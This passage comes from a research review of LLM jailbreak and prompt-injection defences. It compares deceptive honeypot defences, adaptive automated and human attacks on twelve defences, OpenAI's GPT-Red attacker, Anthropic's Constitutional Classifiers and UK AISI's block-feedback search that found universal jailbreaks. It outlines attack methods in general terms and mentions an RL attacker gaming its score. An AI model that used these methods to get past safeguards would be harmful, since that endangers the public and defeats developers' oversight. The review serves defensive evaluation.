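The tests also favoured the defence because GPT-4.1-mini served as both the attacker's judge and, by default, ProAct's stand-in for that judge. The defender could therefore practise on the model it had to fool, though with different instructions, whereas a real attacker could use any judge. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by having other judges rate 100 of the fakes from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full compliance). The average rating was 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini and 4.52 from GPT-5, so a stronger model with ordinary instructions was still mostly fooled.

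### Keeping the attacker talking

Two related defences are designed to keep the attacker engaged. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four cooperating agents. One delays suspicious users with vague replies, and another gives them long, technical-sounding answers that look like progress but contain nothing usable. A third coordinates the replies, and the fourth records the attacker's methods. The system aims to waste the attacker's time and learn from the conversation.

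Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 prepared attack conversations of three to ten turns. They counted an attack as successful if a judge rated at least one answer as clearly harmful. HoneyTrap let through 6% of the attacks on GPT-4 and 9% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the best of four other defences let through 12% and 26%. A judge also rated at least one answer as misleading in 59% of the GPT-4 conversations and 67% of the Gemini conversations.

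Those last figures record how a judge rated the answer, not whether an attacker believed it. The measure of wasted resources counts the tokens used over a fixed number of turns, so it can rise just because the messages are longer, and it doesn't show that attackers stayed longer than they otherwise would have. A few thousand extra tokens cost an automated attacker little, and the defender has to pay for generating the replies.

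*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a safeguard that uses bait to find out what a user wants. A small model adds follow-up questions that seem to offer further help, such as asking what the user plans to do next. An attacker who answers reveals more of their intent, which gives the system more evidence for blocking them. A filter rewrites the main answer to remove anything someone could act on.

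In a preliminary experiment, the system stopped 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. The result doesn't show how much the bait contributed, because the filter rewrites dangerous answers whether or not the attacker takes the bait. The tests also included no harmless requests, so a system that blocked every message would have scored 100%.

The three defences depend on different attacker behaviour. ProAct works best against an attacker that stops when it seems to have succeeded, as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini did. The bait questions require an attacker that keeps talking, like Grok 3 Mini. HoneyTrap also benefits from persistence, but its evasive answers could protect the model even if the attacker left immediately.

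### Attackers who expect a trick

None of the three papers tests an attacker that knows about the deception. Zhao and colleagues left the four attacks at their original settings. Li and colleagues report a test against "adaptive" attackers, but these were single prompts built from known strategies, and nobody had adjusted them to HoneyTrap. Wu and colleagues used one existing multi-turn attack. These tests are much easier than Jain and colleagues' 2023 test of their perplexity filter, which gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence.

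A deception can still work on a target that knows about it. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), researchers hid decoys in software and warned an AI agent that the code might contain them. The agent still confirmed 37.2% fewer real security flaws than an equally warned agent working on code without decoys. Checking suspected decoys used up effort, and the warning alone made the agent find fewer real flaws. A jailbreaker who becomes suspicious of every apparent success could likewise discard real ones.

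Fooling the attacker's judge helps a jailbreak defence less when the answers are easy to check, as many of ProAct's fakes would be. A program can instantly decode Base64, a standard encoding, and the result would show that the string is meaningless. The attacker could also tell its judge never to accept an answer that it can't read. ProAct could then switch to fakes in plain language, but Zhao and colleagues don't test how well it would do with only those.

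An attacker could also plausibly build a better judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its instructions and underlying model, both of which an attacker can change. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), nearly empty answers fooled general-purpose models used to grade answers to questions, but specially trained judges rejected almost all of them. That paper covered a few fixed tricks, whereas ProAct can keep generating new fake responses. Still, an attacker who collected enough of these responses could train a judge on them.

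The defenders' experiments are perhaps the best evidence that a judge can learn to distinguish misleading answers from harmful ones. Li and colleagues' automated judge used a scale on which 2 meant a misleading answer and 4 or more meant a harmful one. Human reviewers using the same scale found a misleading answer in 54% of HoneyTrap's conversations and a harmful one in 6%, close to the automated results. An attacker could use the same judge. Zhao and colleagues must also have separated fake successes from real ones to calculate their success rates, although their description of the metric doesn't make clear how. If a defender can measure the deception automatically and with little effort, an attacker can probably detect it the same way.

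An attacker might not need a better judge during the search. It could make all its planned attempts, save the answers, and check them afterwards with a slower, stricter method. Panfilov and colleagues scored attacks this way and found that, with many attempts, the choice of judge inside the loop no longer affected success. Their judges made ordinary mistakes and did not face a defence built to deceive them, so fake answers from such a defence could still mislead the attacker's revisions. But the fake answers could no longer end the search early, which is the main way ProAct works.

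If attackers recognise ProAct's fake answers, their success rates should return to roughly what they were without it. That makes ProAct a behavioural defence, though a less risky one than the tuned guard in the two-route game. It leaves the target's refusals in place, and an attacker who recognises a fake answer learns little more than they would from a plain refusal. Adding ProAct therefore shouldn't make the model easier to break, unless the developer relies on it instead of fixing the underlying weakness.

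### Honest users who trigger the trap

The greater harm may be to people who aren't attacking. Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's question about malware. A plain refusal is frustrating, but the user knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. ProAct would instead give them a fake answer presented as complete. It instructs its defender model to stress that the answer contains enough detail and to avoid wording that might reveal it as harmless. A user who gets a fake in an unreadable code loses some time, but they may believe one written in plain language.

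Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, but they tested this with a benchmark of ordinary instructions, such as keeping to a certain length or format. Models have no reason to refuse such instructions, so ProAct would rarely act. The relevant test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, and measure how often users received a fake answer and what they did with it.

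Li and colleagues also used only ordinary tasks to check HoneyTrap, and they report the models' scores with the defence but not without it. One of their examples suggests how the system might mistake an honest user for an attacker. In a conversation about political accountability, someone asks about learning from past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, as a history student could. The system gives this message a 55% probability of malice because of where the conversation seems to be heading.

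The bait questions in Wu and colleagues' system are milder, since an honest user may take them as requests for clarification. They could still lead a curious person to say something that the system treats as evidence of bad intent. The experiment included no harmless conversations, so how often that would happen is unknown.

Deception could also mislead people who test models for safety. Researchers and developers use PAIR, TAP and similar tools to find weaknesses before criminals do. A defence that stops these tools early can also hide weaknesses from testers or fill their results with false successes. A developer can switch the deception off for its own tests, but outside researchers may not know it is there.

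### From the person to the judge

When jailbreak attacks are automated, some of the errors that defenders can exploit are made by the judge, the program that decides whether an attack has succeeded. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on one set of requests, about 69% of the successful defences worked because the attacker's judge accepted a fake jailbreak as real. The attacker model could have continued, but the judge's mistake ended the attack.

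The judge's mistakes are easier to exploit and easier to correct than human habits. A defender can practise against a copy of a popular judge thousands of times without the attacker noticing, and a fake response that works will probably fool everyone who uses that judge. But an attacker can replace the judge in a few minutes and share the new version, whereas thousands of people who like role-play jailbreaks won't all change their approach that quickly. Deceptive defences may therefore work well against unmodified attack tools but lose their effect once someone updates the tools.

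Even when a language model runs the attack, a person who wants to use a harmful answer still has to find out whether it works. They can run a piece of malware on a spare computer, but they can't easily check a recipe for a nerve agent without expertise and a laboratory. False answers could therefore remain a useful defence for longest in subjects like chemistry and biology, where checking is slow, expensive and dangerous. The experiments so far haven't tested this, because they ended when a judge scored the answer and didn't follow a person trying to use it.

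## Twelve defences attacked by people and by machines

The defences that deceive an attacker's judge had been tested only against attackers not adapted to them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that twelve other published defences had been tested in the same weak way, so they attacked each one with a method chosen to beat it. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked many of the same defences, which allows an unusually direct comparison of human and automated attackers.

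Two of the defences were tested against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection (instructions hidden in data). Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles emails, travel bookings and chat messages for a user. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions, for example by emailing a stranger.

| Group | Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
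|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted data so that the model can tell it from instructions | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak examples | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injection examples | 100% |
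| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection examples | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifier that looks for attacks | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Classifier that looks for attacks | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifier that looks for attacks | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data disrupts a hidden test task | over 80% |
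| Secret knowledge | MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 89% |

For defences that protect a separate model, the AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The benchmarks differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

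### How the attacks adapted

All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and its weights shifted towards whatever scored well. The evolutionary search kept a pool of candidate texts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising ones, eight at a time. A second model graded each result from 1 to 10, because pass-or-fail grades would not have separated promising failures from the rest. Nasr and colleagues used gradient search only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

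Contestants typed their attacks into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. They competed for $20,000 in prizes and lost points for every token they used, which encouraged them to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

### What a fixed test misses

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared one of these with their evolutionary search on four models, first without a defence and then with each of seven defences:

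| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Search, no defence | Search, range over seven defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 71–99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 61–100% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 64–99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 47–81% |

Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search broke it in three-quarters of cases. As in the two-route game, a fixed test measures the defence against only one habit of the attacker, and a developer who trains or tunes on the same list of attacks makes the problem worse.

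GPT-5 Mini was still harder to break than the other models. Even without a defence, it was harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard, so the choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they expect a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per case, to break GPT-5 Mini as well.

PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across all four models, but it also blocked many legitimate tasks. The share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%. A version that blocked fewer of these tasks might also let more attacks through.

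### A crowd against one search

The contest and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing a task with a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

The gap between 100% and 69% comes partly from how Nasr and colleagues counted successes. The crowd got credit for a scenario if anyone broke it, whereas the search had only one run. If the search had the same 69% chance in every scenario, three independent runs would break about 97% of them. But if it was certain to succeed in 20 scenarios and certain to fail in the other nine, more runs wouldn't help. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so at least some of the failures were probably due to chance.

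Most human attempts also failed. In the Prompt Sandwiching challenge, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. The crowd broke the defence because hundreds of people could each try something different, and some were very skilled. A randomly chosen person would probably have given up before succeeding.

The contest for best individual was nearly a tie. The difference between 75% and 69% is about two of the 29 scenarios, which could easily be chance. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search treated them all alike.

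Other conditions favoured the automated search. The organisers didn't tell contestants which defences they faced, or that there might be any, but the search received the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence, and people with those details might have done better still.

The search was clearly not a best responder, because a best responder would have done at least as well as the crowd. At least one working attack existed in each of the nine scenarios where the search failed. But the search would already have beaten a defence that relied on attackers giving up or repeating well-known attacks word for word.

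The comparison also covers only prompt injection. A program can check whether an agent sent an email to the wrong address, so the attacker can tell clearly whether an attack worked. Whether a jailbreak worked is harder to judge, so the 69% may overstate how well the same search would do at jailbreaking.

### The value of knowing the defence

MELON shows most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the data. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the data, so MELON flags an attack. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

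Without details of the MELON defence, the search still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, because it found texts that happened to work only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the MELON paper's method and implementation, it quickly began producing instructions that applied only to the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%. The added details therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the remaining failures, though this result covers only one defence on one model.

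Contestants didn't know about MELON either, and it slowed some of them down. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. But against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without. Secrecy can make an attack take many more attempts, but 69 human submissions still got past MELON, and anyone can now read how it works.

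An attacker can also learn about a defence by querying it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that was missing for PAIR, on tasks where the attacker had to make a model break its developer's instructions. One version of the attacker made independent attempts, and the other saw the results of its earlier ones. With the same number of queries, the version with feedback succeeded more often, and its advantage was largest when there were many queries. That version got more feedback than most outsiders would, including scores from judge models.

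### Where the searches fell short

Automation's main weakness was the limited range of attacks it tried. The evolutionary search used codes, several languages, poems and fake system messages, but every strategy Nasr and colleagues noticed was already in the literature or online. *AutoPI* (2026) concludes that a test can overstate a defence's strength if it leaves out a technique, however well it adapts the techniques it includes. The contest partly solved this problem by bringing in people with different ideas.

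Most runs levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, long before the limit of 800. Nasr and colleagues suspect that spreading extra queries over parallel attempts would help more than extending one line of attack. Where runs level off depends on the attacker, though. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Its attacks on itself succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with the full budget, so a defender who stopped testing at 150 would have missed more than half of the successes.

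The reinforcement-learning attacker also exploited a flaw in its objective. In the StruQ tests, it had to make the model produce a particular phrase, and it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported successes by hand to exclude such cases.

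### Stronger machines in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a reversal, with an automated attacker outperforming people. It had trained a language model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

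*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that the scenarios came from, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%. Wallace and colleagues call the human result an average success rate, so the 13% probably describes a typical human attack. In the 29-scenario comparison, the crowd's 100% meant that somebody eventually succeeded. By that standard, the crowd in the later contest would probably have scored far above 13%, and GPT-Red's lead would have been smaller.

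It would still be a large improvement over the 2025 search. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that imitates the target's reasoning, and other researchers independently found the same type around the same time. Training can therefore widen the range of attacks that a machine tries.

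That range can also shrink. When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, their attacks often narrowed to one style, which a defence could exploit just as it exploits people's frequent use of role-play. Training against many defenders made the attacks more varied. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses. It was also trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and OpenAI keeps it internal, so ordinary attackers don't have it.

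*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, since models are less likely to follow instructions in images. In a September 2026 test, seven paid experts spent 144 hours attacking banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. Two automated attackers, one using reinforcement learning and the other a language-model agent, also searched for attacks. Zhang and colleagues then pooled all the successful attacks and tried them on every model.

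These are the shares of banking tasks broken without the defence, when the model read the data as text:

| Model | Experts' attacks only | Experts' and automated attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The automated attacks exposed a great deal that the experts had missed in GPT-5.4 mini, so a developer who tested it with only these experts would have badly underestimated the risk. The automated attacks apparently added nothing for the two strongest models, but there the attackers could only reuse attacks developed on other models. Zhang and colleagues also describe the pooled set as slightly larger, so small differences between the columns mean little.

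The picture defence held up much better than most of the twelve. Even with the pooled attacks, the attack success rate fell to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini, though it stayed at 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Fixed tests still overstated the defence's strength. On a separate set of document tasks, seven fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini with the defence in place, but the adapted ones succeeded in 17.8% of cases.

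The evidence from late 2025 therefore indicated that automated attacks could already break defences tested on fixed lists, and that a varied crowd of people could still find attacks that automation missed. The first conclusion has held up well, but GPT-Red has since weakened the second, at least for prompt injection. Nobody has yet repeated the 29-scenario comparison with a 2026 automated attacker and equal budgets.

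Automated approaches also succeeded more often in an older set of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) gives their success rate as 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual approaches. If the participants chose their own methods, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate, which could explain part of the difference.

Recent evidence on jailbreaks shows what automated attacks can do, but does not compare them with human attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign, without human experts, that put 7,826 harmful requests to three models. The models resisted most attacks, but Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers, Fable 5 gave 620 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, counting only those that at least four of five judge models confirmed. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining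 weakness.

### Training on the machine's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types into the chat. This training could create a new dependence on one attacker's habits, so Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on whole scenarios and types of successful attack that they had held back from it. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. They were deliberately difficult and mostly of a different kind, so the results can't be compared directly with the 0.05% failure rate, but they suggest that the protection carries over only partly.

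GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the earlier contest, but this was another fixed test. The people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Some defences don't depend on predicting the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because hidden instructions can't change a finished plan and the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

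*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had to keep secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password. Dangerous chemistry advice has no fixed wording, so checking for it requires a classifier that can judge what an answer means.

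## Constitutional Classifiers under human and automated attack

Anthropic uses such classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People spent thousands of hours trying to get past the classifiers before the first fully automated search succeeded, so the case gives some idea of how much of the protection came from the limits of human attackers.

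### Written rules and invented examples

The system starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the examples of explaining high-school chemistry, which is allowed, and purifying restricted chemicals, which is forbidden. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers add ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

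The researchers use the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier sees only the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the classifier can't take back a decision to stop, one high estimate settles the matter, whatever comes later. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it to predict harm from

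(1 − ω) × (latest estimate) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

and raise ω from 0 to 1 during training. Relying on the highest estimate from the start could have made the training unstable.

The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, because an amateur would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to make such a weapon. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the next.

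### Two tests with people

Anthropic has described two large human tests of early versions of Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report the first, a private contest with a $15,000 prize, held on a prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers the second, a week-long public demo in February 2025 with a top prize of $20,000. Later accounts sometimes mix up the two. Davies and colleagues, for example, attach the $15,000 prize to the public demo.

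| | Prototype contest | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chat interactions |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got answers to all of them | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1 |

In the prototype contest, an answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 jailbreak reports reached that level on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. From usage logs and participants' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure.

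The contest is weak evidence about how a usable safeguard would perform, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The most successful participants also mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded the questions until they looked harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length.

Anthropic then built a far less strict version. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but this was the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

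The public demo was a harder test, and the classifiers held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks, by a two-person team, to be universal, and another to be borderline. Role-play, the favourite tactic of the students in Rome, was among the most successful strategies. If the complexity of human jailbreaks has a limit, that limit didn't protect this system from the best attackers.

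The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't take the steps it would in practice, such as investigating users who repeatedly triggered them.

### A search that saw only the block

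*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a fully automated search whose only feedback from the classifier is whether each query was flagged. The search needs no confidence scores or collection of earlier jailbreaks. It found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The institute tested the results on questions about biological misuse that the search had never seen. A rubric scored each answer by the specific technical details it contained:

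| Safeguard | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with basic follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Without the attack, the average score was zero in both cases. Davies and colleagues explain that the averages overstate what a single attempt would yield because they leave out empty responses. The two sets of questions also differed, so the scores don't show which company had the better safeguard.

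Each query against Constitutional Classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent. In the public demo, people averaged about 81 interactions an hour. At that pace, one person would need more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to send 660,000 queries.

Per query, though, people did at least as well as the automated search. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of human testing on a system with separate input and output classifiers. The testers sent 695,000 queries and found four jailbreaks that drew answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. They reported that each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because the versions, questions and scoring all differed. But it suggests that people could always break the classifiers, and that the thousands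 of hours in the headlines partly reflected how slowly people type and how soon they tire. The automated search removed those limits without doing better per query.

It also received reliable feedback. A classifier that simply blocks queries always shows accurately whether a query was blocked, unlike ProAct, which returns fake jailbreaks. Honest users also need to know when their queries are blocked.

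### What the $330 left out

UK AISI ran the search under favourable conditions, including the use of accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It expects that the repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The low price therefore applies only to attacking the classifier when accounts are exempt from bans.

The search also attacked only the classifiers. The researchers got past the model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found. UK AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so needing one may not be much of an obstacle. Still, the complete attack depended on human work, as did the gradient searches and the attack systems that GPT-5 designed.

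The $330 covers running the finished program, which took months to develop. UK AISI withheld the attack strings, the code and some details. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Davies and colleagues left open how well the search would work against a highly random classifier, which might flag a query on one attempt and pass it on the next.

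Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who would have smaller budgets and would struggle to build such a program. That is a fair defence of the design, but it covers only people who have to find a jailbreak themselves. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the most likely threat as someone using a highly effective jailbreak that is already public. That person would not need the skill to find one and could share the cost of the search with everyone else who used the result.

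Davies and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies replicated it with the institute and began work on mitigations. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

### Reading the question and the answer together

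By the time the institute's result appeared, Anthropic had already rebuilt the classifiers, mainly because of what human testers had found. The output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer in which harmless words stood for dangerous ones. Attackers could also get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a long, innocent text. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between the two lower scores, since it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

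Constitutional Classifiers++ combined three changes. The first was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question. It was more robust, but it increased the compute needed for classification by half. The second was to put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on about a tenth. False alarms at this stage are acceptable because they only send an exchange on for a closer check.

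The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

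In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the decision is based on a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination beat either one alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a compute overhead of roughly 1%.

Human testers attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

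| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The gain in robustness is less certain than the fall in cost, which is beyond doubt. If the final system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming each discovery was independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The evidence for the two-stage version is somewhat stronger, because testers sent it nearly three times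 as many queries.

Human testing can miss universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for that two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that unnamed outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The institute's search may have defeated a different system from the finished one, Constitutional Classifiers++. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and Anthropic began testing the final system on that model's traffic on 1 December. The search therefore isn't direct evidence against Constitutional Classifiers++, though the 1,736 hours of human testing aren't evidence that the system would withstand such a search.

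### Months of patching

According to Anthropic's risk report, the company learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for the stronger classifiers from their launch in May 2025 to February 2026. Its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new one, had more than 100 active participants a month. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped. Contractors who search criminal forums found none for sale, but Anthropic admits that they may not have got into the right places.

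Government testers have kept breaking newer safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It also cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, which states that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS credits the February search with beginning a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. That may be right, but these two cases don't establish it, because CNAS doesn't show that the testers used that method, and UK AISI's staff are also skilled at finding jailbreaks by hand.

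Less expert attackers still seem to find some developers' models harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In its July 2026 results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Fable 5 withstood this test but was jailbroken in another within hours, so calling a model "robust" isn't very informative without a description of the attacker.

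Anthropic made its classifiers stricter for Fable 5, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. It later retrained the biology classifier on revised rules to block far fewer of these. Each adjustment helps some users at the expense of others, and neither setting stops an attacker who can keep trying for a fraction of a cent.

### Counting the flags

The institute instead recommends using the attacker's persistence as evidence. A search that sends hundreds of thousands of queries sets off many flags, which together form a pattern not visible in any single query. Batch-level monitoring looks for such patterns across many queries or accounts rather than judging each exchange alone.

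Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the signal could be. Suppose the classifier flagged one in ten of the 660,000 queries, or 66,000. Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so ordinary users would have to send 132 million queries to get 66,000 refusals. If the developer banned every account at its twentieth flag, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries.

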